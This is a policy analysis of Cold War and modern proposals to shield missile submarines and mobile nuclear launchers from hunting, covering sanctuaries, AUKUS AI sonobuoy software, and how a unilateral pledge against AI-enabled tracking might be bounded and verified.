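Perse also found meaning in what American officials left out. They often told Congress that the Soviet navy was preparing to defend its missile submarines against Western attack, but on those occasions they never added that the United States had no intention of attacking them. Since 1974, officials had said that they might respond in kind to attacks on American strategic forces. They also described hunting American missile submarines as a main task of the Soviet navy. A Soviet analyst who considered both statements would have expected the United States to hunt Soviet missile submarines in return.

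Against this background, Perse judged that the denials probably lacked plausibility. That inference is reasonable, but his method could not have produced much evidence against it, because he searched for statements that pointed towards a hunt. He cites no Soviet document that shows how anyone in Moscow interpreted the 1980 sentence, or whether anyone there read it. He also mentions no presidential speech or change in the Navy's purchases that might have given the sentence more weight. The episode shows that more prominent statements can overshadow a low-profile denial, but it is a poor test of a declaration that a president announces and officials then repeat.

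### Garwin's sanctuaries and Brezhnev's offer

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had proposed a more ambitious plan in 1972. According to Hayes (1982) in *SSBN Survivability*, each superpower would have had wide areas of ocean where its missile submarines could patrol freely. The other side would have had to keep its anti-submarine forces and underwater sensors out of those areas.

Garwin thought American submarines were probably safe without an agreement. He wanted one to calm "exaggerated fears" that a sudden advance in anti-submarine warfare might neutralize them. People now have similar fears about a sudden advance in AI. He also wanted to prevent the accidental destruction of missile submarines in a conventional war. A submarine on its way to a sanctuary in wartime would travel on the surface or tow a buoy that sent a special signal. If a hunter was still unsure, it could ask the submarine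 to surface.

The zones had to be large compared with the range of sensors and weapons, but small enough to leave shipping lanes open. One objection to sanctuaries is that an enemy could bombard the whole of a small zone without finding the submarines first. Brian McCue, in a 1980 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hayes cites, calculated the explosive power needed. He assumed that a one-megaton warhead would destroy any submarine within 3.5 nautical miles, an area of about 38 square nautical miles, and added 35% for overlaps and misses. The Sea of Okhotsk covers about 439,000 square nautical miles, so an attacker would have needed the equivalent of some 15,600 one-megaton warheads. By the same measure, the whole American arsenal came to about 4,300 and the Soviet one to about 8,000. Both arsenals are much smaller now, so the objection is even weaker.

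In March 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that both sides withdraw their missile submarines from their "extensive combat patrol areas" and keep them within agreed limits. The offer sounded similar to Garwin's plan, but it restricted the submarines trying to hide rather than the forces hunting them. Soviet submarines in their bastions would have lost little, while American submarines would have lost access to much of the open ocean.

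The White House replied that this was not a serious proposal, because a smaller patrol area would make American submarines more vulnerable. Hayes thinks the Soviet Union mainly wanted to push American missiles further from its shores to get more warning of an attack. Combining that real security interest with the separate aim of protecting submarines against hunters made it easy for Washington to refuse both.

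### Hayes's five measures

Hayes, a US Navy officer writing a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined five measures that might make both sides more confident about their missile submarines.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Hayes's verdict for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctuaries | Anti-submarine forces in named seas | Only in return for a large Soviet concession |
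| No trailing with active sonar | Pursuit that the missile submarine can hear | Cheap, but a bad precedent |
| No large fixed active sonars | Powerful transmitters that could search whole seas | Cheap, but a bad precedent |
| A cap on attack submarines | The number of hunters | Reject |
| No tests of plunging warheads | Missile warheads that dive into the sea and explode at depth | Worth having, but only marginally useful |

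McCue's proposed cap would have limited each side to half as many attack submarines as its rival had missile submarines. On Hayes's figures, the United States could have kept 31 of its 79 attack submarines and the Soviet Union 16 of its 52, or 16 of 99 if the count included nuclear submarines that carried cruise missiles. But Hayes thought the US Navy might already have too few attack submarines to protect its ships and supply routes.

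The United States would have given up nothing by accepting a ban on testing plunging warheads, since it had shown no interest in building them. But a country might develop one without a full test, and neither arsenal was large enough to bombard the likely patrol areas. In 1978 the United States had separately proposed a ban on testing submarine missiles on low, fast flight paths, which would shorten the warning of an attack. Soviet negotiators said they might agree if the package also included severe limits on anti-submarine warfare.

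Hayes put the measures through four tests: verifiability, enforceability, symmetry and desirability.

Verifiability means that each side can check whether the other is complying. The two sonar bans would be fairly easy to check. Nobody could secretly build a transmitter powerful enough to fill a sea with sound, and everyone would hear it once it was on. A submarine would also notice a rival trailing it with active sonar. A sanctuary is harder to check because its owner must detect intruders that are trying to be quiet, but the owner can use its own aircraft and sensors and choose how much to spend on them. Hayes thought such checks would work near home but that the Soviet navy had little chance of catching an American intruder in the open ocean.

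All three were weak on enforceability, or what a state can do about a breach. A government could complain to the joint commission that handled disputes under the existing arms agreements, but the accused state could deny everything. A captain caught trailing a missile submarine could claim to have mistaken it for an attack submarine, though Hayes expected that excuse to lose credibility quickly. The only real penalty a state could impose was to abandon the agreement or build the same system.

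A measure is symmetric if it requires the same of both sides. No two seas are alike, so the parties to a sanctuary agreement would have had to accept zones that were only roughly equal. The ban on active trailing set the same rule for both sides but would have favoured the United States, whose submarines followed their targets by listening. Soviet submarines heard less well and would probably have needed active sonar to follow an American boat. The ban on fixed sonars would have favoured the Soviet Union, which had fewer suitable places to put them.

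The remaining question was whether the United States would be better off. A ban on active trailing would have been easy to check, and the US Navy would have given up almost nothing, less than the Soviet navy. Hayes still advised against it, because Moscow might use it as a "foot in the door" to demand limits on the American network of seabed hydrophones or on patrol aircraft. He made the same argument against a ban on fixed active sonars, which neither side had deployed. This argument would rule out almost any restraint, however harmless, and Hayes admitted that Washington could have accepted the first proposal and rejected the next.

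His verdict on sanctuaries had a firmer basis. The United States kept about half its strategic warheads on submarines that the Soviet navy could rarely find, so it did not need a protected zone and would have gained nothing by making its patrols more predictable. Hayes could imagine at most "half a sanctuary", in which American submarine hunters would stay out of a few places such as the Kara Sea while American missile submarines could still patrol anywhere. Moscow would have had to make concessions elsewhere in return, and Hayes doubted that it would offer much for protection in icy waters that it could probably defend already.

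### Objections from allies and the Navy

A sanctuary could also cause problems with nearby allies. Johan Jørgen Holst, a senior official in Norway's defence ministry whom Hayes quotes, thought that if Western forces agreed to leave the Barents Sea, they would have to stop watching part of it, which could make Norway's role in NATO's surveillance harder to sustain. He also feared that Moscow would later use the sanctuary to claim better access to oil and gas, or to move the disputed seabed boundary. In the Pacific, Washington was pressing Japan to spend more on defence because of the growing Soviet fleet, so granting that fleet a protected sea would have looked inconsistent.

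British ministers rejected the idea twice. In 1985, according to Hansard (1985), the record of parliamentary debates, a defence minister told an MP that a sanctuary agreement would not reduce the number of weapons and would be complex to verify. Two years later, according to Hansard (1987), another minister said that limits on submarine operations would probably hurt the West because it depended more on the sea.

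The two MPs had asked about different kinds of limit from Garwin's, which affects how much weight the point about verification deserves. One wanted to keep hostile submarines away from the American and Soviet coasts. The other suggested that the Royal Navy limit its operations in the Barents Sea if Soviet submarines did the same in the eastern Atlantic. Britain would then have had to check for Soviet submarines across a large stretch of open ocean, whereas a state checking its own sanctuary has a smaller and more familiar area to search.

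By this time the Soviet Union was proposing naval limits of almost every kind. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, counted nearly two dozen major initiatives between July 1986 and October 1989. They included ocean sanctuaries, nuclear-free zones, limits on exercises and the closure of foreign bases. Lacy judged that Moscow had not thought the sanctuaries through. It had not explained what the American sanctuaries would look like, given that American missile submarines did not gather in defended waters. It also rarely said whether the other side would fire on a ship that strayed into a forbidden zone, seize it or only complain.

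American admirals opposed the whole package. The Naval Submarine League's *Zones of Peace* reports that Admiral Carlisle Trost, then head of the Navy, warned in March 1988 that Soviet proposals for northern waters would reduce stability and make it harder to deter an attack on Europe. The article also suggests that a Soviet scholar who promoted sanctuaries was probably part of a disinformation campaign, though it concedes that Americans had raised the same idea in unofficial talks with him. In 1989, Admiral Larson told Congress that naval limits could force American ships into predictable patterns, and that closing areas of sea would conflict with international law.

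The most candid objection to sanctuaries comes from Gray (1989), in *An Approach to Naval Arms Control*, a paper that the Naval War College commissioned but did not necessarily endorse. Gray's objectives for judging any proposal include both to "preserve the ability to menace Soviet SSBN's" and to keep American missile submarines secure. For someone who holds both aims, an effective sanctuary would be undesirable because it would remove a Soviet fear that the Navy wanted to keep. Better sonar or inspection could not have answered that objection.

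### Proposals since the Cold War

The idea survived among academics and disarmament groups. In 2009 Anatoli Diakov and Frank von Hippel, a Russian and an American physicist, suggested that both countries make declarations. The United States would promise to keep its attack submarines out of Russia's side of the Arctic and its missile submarines out of the North Atlantic. Russia would promise to keep its Northern Fleet's missile submarines in the Arctic, away from the American east coast. Of these proposals, this is the closest to a modern pledge, since each government would simply state what it would do.

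Regehr (2018) revived the proposal in *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*, written for the Simons Foundation in Canada. Regehr argues that if nobody hunts Russian missile submarines in their home waters, the submarines have no reason to come closer to North America, where their missiles would arrive with less warning. The United States would therefore benefit from a sanctuary even if it never used one itself. Hayes had given this benefit little weight, though he noted that each side had an interest in keeping the other's missiles at a distance. The benefit depends on Russia choosing to keep its submarines in home waters, so Regehr would have both countries promise to keep missile submarines away from each other's territory.

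Singer (2017), who directed an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, reached a similar plan by another route. His main worry was that a country hit by a missile from the sea might not know who had fired it and might retaliate against the wrong state. He proposed dividing the oceans into three kinds of zone:

- In coastal zones, only the adjacent nuclear power could collect data in the water or air that might substantially help to reveal submarines. The South China Sea and the Gulf of Mexico are among his examples.
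- In a wider zone beyond, that country's missile submarines could patrol, and others would agree not to trail them.
- Further out, no vessel could carry nuclear weapons.

Singer's coastal zones come closer than any other sanctuary to limiting what AI would need, because a rival could not gather local recordings to train its software. To verify compliance, he proposes that each missile submarine carry a sealed navigation device that occasionally, perhaps once a day, releases enough information to show that the boat has not entered a forbidden zone. A drone could carry the message away from the submarine before sending it. Singer specifies that the information must not help anyone target the submarine, but each message could still give a rival's data-fusion software a new clue.

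In 2024 Alexander MacDonald, not the MacDonald who studied the tracking of mobile launchers, put sanctuaries near the end of a longer programme in *A Menu of Arctic Specific Confidence Building and Arms Control Measures*. He wants Arctic states to restart the military talks that broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, then agree on a code of conduct, and only then negotiate over submarines. Nobody has drawn detailed boundaries for the zones that earlier writers suggested, so he proposes starting from each country's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast. He also argues that melting will gradually remove the ice cover that now helps hide Arctic submarines, which would make an agreement more valuable to both sides.

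MacDonald repeats a 1983 Canadian proposal to limit attack submarines to fewer than two or three times the number of a rival's missile submarines. By Regehr's count, the United States had 54 attack submarines in 2018 and Russia had up to 12 missile submarines. A limit of three to one would have required the United States to give up at least 18 attack submarines, even though it also needed them against China. MacDonald admits he does not know how the rule would account for China, and he recognises that such proposals may never get beyond advocacy groups.

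### Why no government adopted them

Some of the reasons were specific to the period. Hayes and other Western officers worried about convoys carrying troops and supplies across the Atlantic when the Soviet Union had, by Lacy's figures, 260 to 280 attack submarines. By Regehr's count, Russia had 49 in 2018. Moscow also tied sanctuaries to demands that would have crippled the US Navy elsewhere, and by 1990 it had little left to offer in exchange. A narrower proposal today need not face either problem.

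Other objections to sanctuaries still apply. Sanctuaries would protect mainly Russian and Chinese boats. Norway would worry about a sanctuary in the Barents Sea, which it borders, and Japan and the Philippines would have similar worries about Chinese sanctuaries nearby. A treaty between two countries cannot keep a third country's navy out of international waters. Gray's objection also still has supporters. Regehr cites a former naval intelligence official who told Congress that the Navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it.

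Hayes and the White House rejected these ideas partly because they thought American submarines were safe. If AI made those submarines easier to find, Washington would have its own reason to want limits. Most of the evidence suggests this will not happen soon, so for now a pledge would have to appeal to the American interest in a calmer rival.

### What the record implies for a pledge on AI

A unilateral declaration would avoid many of the problems that defeated the sanctuaries. Governments would not have to agree on which seas were equivalent, settle the status of British and French submarines or find somewhere to negotiate. Lacy recognized this advantage in 1991, suggesting that the United States, as the stronger naval power, could restrain itself without a treaty, for example by holding large exercises less often or further from Soviet waters. It could then adjust its policy if circumstances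 changed.

But Lacy also reports a case in which openness failed to reassure. In 1989 the United States and its allies held a large exercise in the North Pacific. A Soviet admiral said later that year that Moscow had known about it for a year. Soviet officers were still alarmed when they saw how many ships had gathered, and they sent aircraft to watch. Advance notice did not change the fact that the ships could have begun fighting within minutes. A pledge on AI would face the same difficulty if the satellites, hydrophones and attack submarines all stayed in place.

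The history of the 1980 sentence suggests more specific precautions. A promise to forgo only a "disarming" strike would leave the same gap as the 1981 text. Officials would also have to stop contradicting the promise. Regehr quotes a 2018 document in which the commander of American submarine forces described their main role as holding an adversary's "strategic assets at risk". A Russian or Chinese analyst who repeated Perse's exercise today would probably give the commander's description more weight than a promise about software.

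Perse thinks that leaving the pledge out of the 1983 statement probably increased Soviet concern. If so, a government that lets a pledge lapse may leave its rival more worried than if it had never made one.

Supporters of a pledge have a better precedent in the autumn of 1991, when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev separately promised to stop deploying short-range nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines. Lacy had just written that it would be extremely difficult to verify whether a ship's weapons were nuclear. The two governments went ahead without a treaty, and Regehr reports that their attack submarines had not carried such weapons in the 27 years since. But the presidents announced the change themselves, acted within weeks of each other and removed weapons their navies already had. They also acted as the Cold War was ending, when each had unusually good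 reason to believe the other.

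## Can the hunt for nuclear forces be separated from ordinary warfare?

In 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev could withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from their ships and still use the ships in conventional war. A navy can't give up searching for missile submarines as easily, because it uses the same sonar, aircraft, attack submarines and software to protect its convoys. The overlap is greater on land, where some launchers can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles. A pledge would have to forbid using this equipment to hunt nuclear forces while still allowing its use in conventional war.

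### Convoy defence and the hunt for missile submarines

Stefanick distinguishes tactical from strategic anti-submarine warfare (ASW) by target. Tactical ASW protects warships, merchant ships and places on land from attack submarines, while strategic ASW seeks to find, follow and perhaps destroy missile submarines. Both use largely the same equipment. According to Perse, Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, who directed the US Navy's anti-submarine and ocean surveillance programmes, told the Senate in 1976 that the tactical systems the Navy was buying worked against both Soviet attack submarines and Soviet missile submarines.

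But missile submarines are harder to hunt than submarines that attack convoys. As SIPRI pointed out in 1974, missile submarines avoid surface ships, while a submarine attacking a convoy has to approach it. The escorts can therefore wait for the attacker. If the attacker's weapons have a range of 50 kilometres, the escorts have to watch about 7,900 square kilometres of sea around the convoy, compared with 3 million in Stefanick's example of a search for missile submarines. The difference shrinks if the attacker has missiles with a range of 300 kilometres, because the escorts then have to watch about 283,000 square kilometres.

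A navy can also protect its shipping even if it misses most enemy submarines on any one passage. *Military Uses of Ocean Space* (Zedalis, 1979) describes traditional ASW as the gradual destruction of submarines as they pass barriers on their way to and from port. If a barrier sinks one submarine in ten on each passage, about 65% will be gone after ten passages, which could decide a long war over supplies. The same barrier would be almost useless for a disarming strike, so a navy can be good enough at ASW to protect its convoys without coming close to threatening a rival's whole missile submarine fleet.

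In wartime, the hunt for missile submarines would still get mixed up with the hunt for attack submarines. Hayes notes that NATO's barrier between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could have sunk Soviet missile submarines as well as the attack submarines it was meant to stop. Murphy told the Senate that the Navy would fight enemy submarines as far forward as possible, near their bases, which missile submarines also used.

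The roles of ballistic-missile submarines and attack submarines overlap. Ballistic-missile submarines carry torpedoes and can sink ships. The US Navy plans to put its new nuclear cruise missile on attack submarines, so a Russian captain who found an attack submarine would not be able to tell whether it was part of the American nuclear force.

### What the admirals told Congress

For more than a decade, American officials told Congress that they could not separate hunting Soviet missile submarines from ordinary antisubmarine warfare. In a written answer from 1974, quoted by Perse, the Pentagon said there was "no practical way" to do so. In 1976 Murphy said that in a war the Navy would not be able to tell Soviet attack submarines from missile submarines. A year later Vice Admiral Robert Kaufman said all enemy submarines would be "fair game". In 1985 Senator Cohen asked Admiral Lee Baggett,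 the Navy's director of naval warfare, whether a hunter could tell the two types apart. Baggett did not believe anyone could do so with certainty in combat, or even just before a war, and he expected the problem "to get worse in the future".

These witnesses had an interest in that answer. A navy that admitted it could tell the two apart might have had to accept a rule requiring it to do so, which Baggett said would be "very, very onerous". Hayes, writing in 1982 from unclassified sources, was more confident, because every submarine's machinery and propellers are in slightly different condition, so passive sonar can sometimes identify the individual boat as well as its class. Both could be right, since Baggett was talking about certainty, and a hunter that has followed a submarine for hours knows far more about it than one that picks up a faint sound during a battle.

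AI could give a crew in combat some of what Hayes's patient listener had. Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, says in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* that navies have used AI algorithms against submarines for about a decade, and that the most advanced ones focus on picking weak signals out of background noise. Navies do not publish how often their software confuses missile submarines with attack submarines.

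Where the hunt takes place may matter more than how good the software is. Suppose software correctly labels 95% of missile submarines and 95% of attack submarines. Near a convoy, where perhaps one submarine in 100 is a missile submarine, only about one in 1,900 of the contacts labeled as attack submarines would really be a missile submarine. In a bastion where one submarine in three is a missile submarine, the figure would be about one in 39. If a navy relied on these labels to sink 20 submarines in the bastion, it would have about a 40% chance of sinking at least one missile submarine by mistake. Raising the accuracy to 99% would cut that chance to about 10%, but each sinking would still be almost ten times as likely to be a mistake as one near the convoy at 95% accuracy.

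The software would also mistake some attack submarines for missile submarines. At 95% accuracy, it would mislabel one attack submarine in 20, and a captain who spared that submarine might then be attacked by it.

### Sparing a submarine means identifying it

A captain who wants to spare a missile submarine has to identify it first. The captain then knows where a missile submarine was at a particular time, which is exactly the information the pledge would deny. The software also has to be trained on recordings of missile submarines, so someone has to keep recording them in peacetime. *Antisubmarine warfare and national security* (Garwin, 1972) lists the number of enemy submarines in each class and their noise levels among the intelligence that a hunt starts from.

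Air forces face a milder version of this problem when they keep lists of hospitals so that pilots will not bomb them. It is milder because a hospital, unlike a missile submarine, does not rely on a secret location for its safety.

The submarine could identify itself, as Garwin suggested for boats travelling to a sanctuary. Hayes found it hard to imagine a missile submarine ever telling a pursuer what it was.

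A navy could instead limit what its own crews do with the information. A crew that identified a missile submarine could break off, delete the recording and tell headquarters only that it had found nothing to attack. Data-fusion software at headquarters would then have no missile-submarine positions to combine. But the next crew might waste hours on the same submarine, or misidentify it and sink it. The navy would also lose recordings that could help prevent later mistakes.

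Another option is to train the software to recognise only attack submarines and put everything else, from whales to missile submarines, into one category. The navy would then hold less information about the rival's deterrent, but it would probably make more mistakes, because the software would not have been trained to recognise the missile submarines it was supposed to avoid. The same knowledge of missile submarines that helps a navy avoid sinking them by accident also makes their owner less secure.

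### AUKUS and the P-8A

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is already using AI to find submarines. In December 2023 it announced plans for AI on the P-8A Poseidon, an aircraft that drops floating hydrophones called sonobuoys. That month Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), the partners tested AI models in an American exercise in March 2025 and then used them live aboard an Australian P-8A that summer. In June 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026) said that Britain planned to use the algorithms on its own aircraft.

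The partners say the models classify undersea data and help crews locate and identify targets faster than people could alone. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* calls those targets "adversary submarines" without saying which kinds. If the software labels missile submarines separately, crews could use that label to avoid them or to look for them. If it doesn't, a crew could follow a missile submarine without knowing it.

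A promise by Washington alone would also leave a large gap. Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024) reports that the software lets each country process data from the others' sonobuoys. Even close allies treat such data as highly sensitive because it shows what each is tracking and where. Australia could follow a Chinese missile submarine and pass its position to an American crew that Washington had promised would not look for it. The partners would need a common rule about which contacts to share.

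They would also need a rule about retraining, because a government could remove missile submarines from a model's training data and put them back soon afterwards. In an answer to the UK Parliament (2026), the British government described an AUKUS "AI Toolbox" for rapidly training, retraining and sharing models.

Aircraft like the P-8A would have limited use against a defended bastion. Hayes judged that an earlier American patrol aircraft, the P-3, would be very vulnerable there to missiles from ships and other aircraft. In wartime, patrol aircraft are more useful around convoys and straits, where most of the submarines they meet are likely to be attack submarines. The three navies might therefore lose little by keeping the AUKUS software out of the Barents Sea or the Sea of Okhotsk.

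Separating the two is much harder in the South China Sea, because Chinese missile submarines patrol there and it could become a battlefield in a war over Taiwan. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that foreign conventional forces, including drones, could track and attack these submarines in a crisis, leaving Beijing to decide how to respond to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear force. Stefanick quotes David Logan, who suggests that the United States may have to give up some conventional advantages to reduce this risk, for instance by limiting anti-submarine warfare against Chinese missile submarines.

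### Launchers that can carry either warhead

China's DF-26 is a road-mobile missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It can reach Guam, where the United States operates bombers and submarines, and one version is designed to attack ships. American commanders would want to destroy DF-26 launchers early in a war over Taiwan even if China had no nuclear weapons.

Better software might distinguish missile submarines from attack submarines, because they are different boats. It can't do the same for nuclear and conventional DF-26s, because a satellite image of the launcher doesn't show which warhead the missile carries. An American analyst who wanted to spare the nuclear ones would have to look for other clues, such as special guards or a convoy from a nuclear storage site. That would mean watching China's warheads even more closely than its launchers.

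Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* (2024) warns that the American style of warfare and China's mixing of nuclear and conventional missile forces could together cause accidental escalation. A pledge that covered the DF-26 would reduce that danger, but it would also require American commanders to leave alone missiles that could destroy their bases. It would give China a reason to mix its forces further, since every nuclear-capable launcher would protect the conventional missiles that used the same vehicle. No American government is likely to accept such a pledge.

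A narrower pledge could cover only the launchers for China's intercontinental missiles, the DF-31A/AG and DF-41. These missiles have a nuclear role, and their launchers are larger than the DF-26's, so software could tell them apart in a sharp image. The pledge would protect the weapons that matter most to China's ability to retaliate against the United States, but it would leave out the DF-26 launcher, which is the most likely to cause a mistake.

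North Korea also mixes nuclear and conventional forces. In 2023 it displayed a small nuclear warhead, the Hwasan-31, with posters showing it inside several short-range missiles and other weapons. With conventional warheads, such missiles could still hit Seoul or South Korean air bases within minutes. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan therefore calls for finding and destroying launchers, preemptively if an attack looks imminent. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and would keep looking for these launchers whatever the United States promised.

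Ukraine has a similar reason to hunt Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire nuclear missiles but have also fired conventional ones at Ukrainian cities. Its government could hardly agree to spare the launchers because they can carry nuclear warheads, which Russia has not used.

### Data collected for other purposes

Some data that could help find nuclear forces is collected for other purposes. About 4,000 drifting floats in the international Argo programme measure ocean temperature and salinity. Climate scientists need these measurements, and navies can use them to predict how sound will travel. In 2017, hydrophones used to detect banned nuclear tests picked up a sound from near the last known position of the *San Juan*, an Argentine submarine that had sunk. A submarine breaking up under pressure is extremely loud, so the same hydrophones might not detect a quiet one on patrol.

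Groups that monitor illegal fishing use software to search satellite radar data for "dark" vessels, which have turned off their tracking beacons. The same software could flag a submarine leaving port on the surface. Optical fibre that warns cable companies when an anchor or a fishing net threatens their cables can also pick up other sounds. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) describes a single project, with deliveries from 2027, to equip underwater drones for both protecting seabed infrastructure and anti-submarine warfare. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea, not everyone will* lists dark vessels, submarine movements and anomalies around cables among the things the same kind of surveillance may track.

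One commercial satellite company photographs nearly all the world's land every day, with each pixel covering about 3 metres. At that resolution, a 170-metre submarine at a pier would be nearly 60 pixels long, but a 20-metre launcher would be only six or seven, too few to identify it reliably. Sharper commercial satellites, with pixels of about 30 centimetres, would show the launcher as more than 60 pixels long, but they cannot photograph everywhere every day.

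In 2021 academic researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 new Chinese missile silos. If they published a similar map of mobile launchers, a government that had promised not to search for them could still read it.

A pledge could forbid a government to train military search software on civilian data, buy a tracking service from a company, or combine civilian data with its own to locate protected forces. This would be more realistic than banning the collection of such data, which would stop a great deal of useful science and would never work. The government would still have to decide whether an officer may look at a published map.

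### Four ways to draw the line

A pledge could separate the hunt for nuclear forces from ordinary warfare by target, by place, by how long a hunter follows a target, or by how many it follows at once. The limits below are examples.

| Line | Permitted | Forbidden | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Using AI to find attack submarines near a convoy | Using AI to search for missile submarines | A DF-26 that might carry either warhead |
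| Place | AI-assisted search between Greenland and Iceland | The same search in the Kara Sea | An attack submarine that sinks a ship and returns to protected waters |
| Duration | Following an unidentified submarine for six hours | Following a missile submarine for a week | Ten aircraft that each follow it for an hour and pool their reports |
| Number | Knowing where one Russian missile submarine is | Knowing where all of them are at once | The only boat that Britain has at sea |

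Defining the restriction by target fits the pledge's purpose most closely, but it depends entirely on identifying the target. Tritten argued in 1988 that restricting the technology of strategic anti-submarine warfare (ASW) without restricting tactical ASW was "obviously not practical". NATO needed advanced ASW to get its convoys to Europe, while the Soviet bloc could fight there without depending on supplies by sea. It is still impractical to restrict sonar and torpedoes for strategic ASW alone. Software is easier to separate because a navy can choose what to train it on and which contacts it reports, but the AI Toolbox suggests that a navy could quickly reverse those choices.

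Putting certain waters off limits to submarine hunting would avoid the need to tell missile submarines from attack submarines. Tritten objected that such protected zones would force Western governments to reveal where their own submarines patrolled. That objection applies to an exchange of zones, but a unilateral pledge could name only Russian and Chinese waters. The larger difficulty is that in wartime a rival's attack submarines could use the protected waters as a refuge between attacks. The pledge could lapse if they did, but the missile submarines would then lose its protection when they most needed it.

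Duration matters because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, hunters must keep a submarine's position current until they can attack. But a pledge that limits tracking time offers little protection against a planned strike unless it also limits how many submarines a navy may follow at once. Suppose the pledge allowed a navy to follow each missile submarine for no more than six hours a week. The navy could choose to follow five during the same six hours and attack then. If it followed them at unrelated times, the chance of its following all five at any given moment would be about one in 17 million.

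The limit on how many submarines a navy may follow at once deals most directly with the risk of a disarming strike. Brooks rejected restrictions on anti-submarine warfare partly because he thought a navy could not put a whole fleet at risk at once. In the past, the number of attack submarines a navy had set a rough limit on how many boats it could follow. Hayes cites McCue's estimate that the United States would have needed 455 attack submarines to follow 75 Soviet missile submarines covertly, though Hayes thought such figures "somewhat fanciful". If AI could link scattered contacts into reliable tracks, a navy might follow many submarines from one computer centre, without a separate pursuer for each.

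But to know whether it was under the limit, a navy would need a central count of the missile submarines it was following, and that count could become the start of a map of their locations. Allies would also have to share a single limit, because if Australia, Britain and the United States could each follow two boats, they could together follow all six of China's missile submarines. Even a limit of one would be too high to protect Britain, which usually has only one missile submarine on patrol.

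At sea, a limit by place is the most workable of the four in peacetime, especially in waters such as the Kara Sea that convoys do not need. A limit by number would be a useful second one against a state with several boats on patrol. On land, roads and garrisons can serve both kinds of missile, so a limit by target makes more sense, provided it covers only intercontinental launchers. The pledge would have to exclude the DF-26 and North Korea's short-range missiles.

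## Could anyone see that a state was holding back?

Rivals could see part of what a state gave up by keeping a pledge, but very little of the rest. Finding submarines and launchers requires ships, aircraft, drones, satellites and seabed cables, most of which other governments already watch. It also requires software to combine the sensor data, and that software can run in an ordinary server room on a network closed to foreigners. A promise to limit sensors is therefore much easier to check than a promise to limit data fusion, although limiting fusion would restrict the hunt more.

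### What the sensors reveal

A rival has its best chance of spotting a seabed listening array while a ship is laying it. The ship moves slowly along its route for days or weeks in view of satellites, and the cable usually has to come ashore somewhere. Once laid, the array makes no sound that would reveal it, because hydrophones only receive. A rival that had watched the ship would know roughly where the cable lay, but not which parts of it were sensors or how sensitive they were. The United States did not officially acknowledge its Cold War hydrophone network until 1991. A state may not even need a ship, because it could connect distributed acoustic sensing equipment in a building to the shore end of a telecommunications cable and turn the nearest stretch into a sensor.

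Survey ships and patrol aircraft are easy to follow, and a rival would soon notice if they stopped coming. But a map of the seabed stays useful for decades after the survey, and aircraft that keep flying look the same whether or not their software labels missile submarines. Satellites can photograph underwater drones in a shipyard or on a pier, so a rival could estimate how many a navy owned, but it would have to guess where they were once they dived.

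Satellites are the easiest sensors to count. Even amateur observers publish their orbits, so a launcher crew can work out when each one will pass overhead. A rival can also learn something about a radar satellite's performance from its transmissions. The smallest difference in distance that an imaging radar can resolve is *c* / 2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the width of the frequency band it transmits. If a receiver on the ground picked up pulses 600 megahertz wide, its owner would know that the radar could separate objects 25 centimetres apart. A camera sends out no such pulses, so a rival has to estimate its sharpness from the size of the satellite.

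Trailing is harder to observe, unless the pursuer uses active sonar. A missile submarine's owner could still work out the maximum number of pursuers by counting the rival's attack submarines in port. If the US Navy had 50 attack submarines and satellites showed 32 at their piers, at most 18 could be following anyone that day. This count would be less useful if drones and seabed sensors took over the tracking.

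### Why data fusion leaves almost no trace

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that an outsider may be able to see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm that uses them. Data fusion may not involve a vehicle that an outsider could look at.

The computers need not be large either. In the earlier example, 31,800 sensors were spread across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. If each had a single hydrophone, sampled 4,000 times a second at 16 bits, the raw sound would total about 2 gigabits a second, which one optical fibre can carry. If each sensor instead sent ten short reports an hour, the centre would receive about 88 a second. Linking those reports into tracks takes far more computing than receiving them, but it could probably be done in a building that would not stand out in satellite images.

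A state that pledged not to use AI to locate missile submarines and mobile launchers would still collect the data needed to do so, because ordinary warfare requires the same sonar contacts and images of roads. It could buy the same sensors, employ many of the same analysts and store the same recordings as a state that broke the pledge. The only difference might be that the second state ran a program joining two databases already on the same network.

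Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states cannot reliably learn what another state is computing unless it cooperates. They rate how well the parties to several kinds of agreement could check compliance, now and after five years of serious preparation. The rating for rules on computing in data centres rises from "no" to "yes". The rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited", because the devices are mobile and armies will not let rivals examine them. Tracking software could fall into either group, since a navy could run it ashore or aboard a patrol aircraft.

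### Budgets, exercises, movements and leaks

A published budget with no money for a tracking network would be fair evidence that a government was not building satellites or seabed arrays on a large scale, because these cost billions. It would be poor evidence that the government was not developing tracking software, which can cost far less. Fifty engineers at $300,000 each cost $15 million a year, or about one dollar in every 67,000 of a $1 trillion defence budget, and the team could be part of a programme for protecting convoys.

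Exercises are better evidence of what a navy intends. If American crews stopped practising torpedo attacks under the Arctic ice, Russia would probably notice, and the crews would gradually lose the skill. But ending exercises at sea would not show that analysts had stopped rehearsing the hunt on computers. A rival could also see patrol aircraft and surveillance ships withdraw from waters near its bases, but they could return within days, and the rival could not easily confirm that the submarines had left with them.

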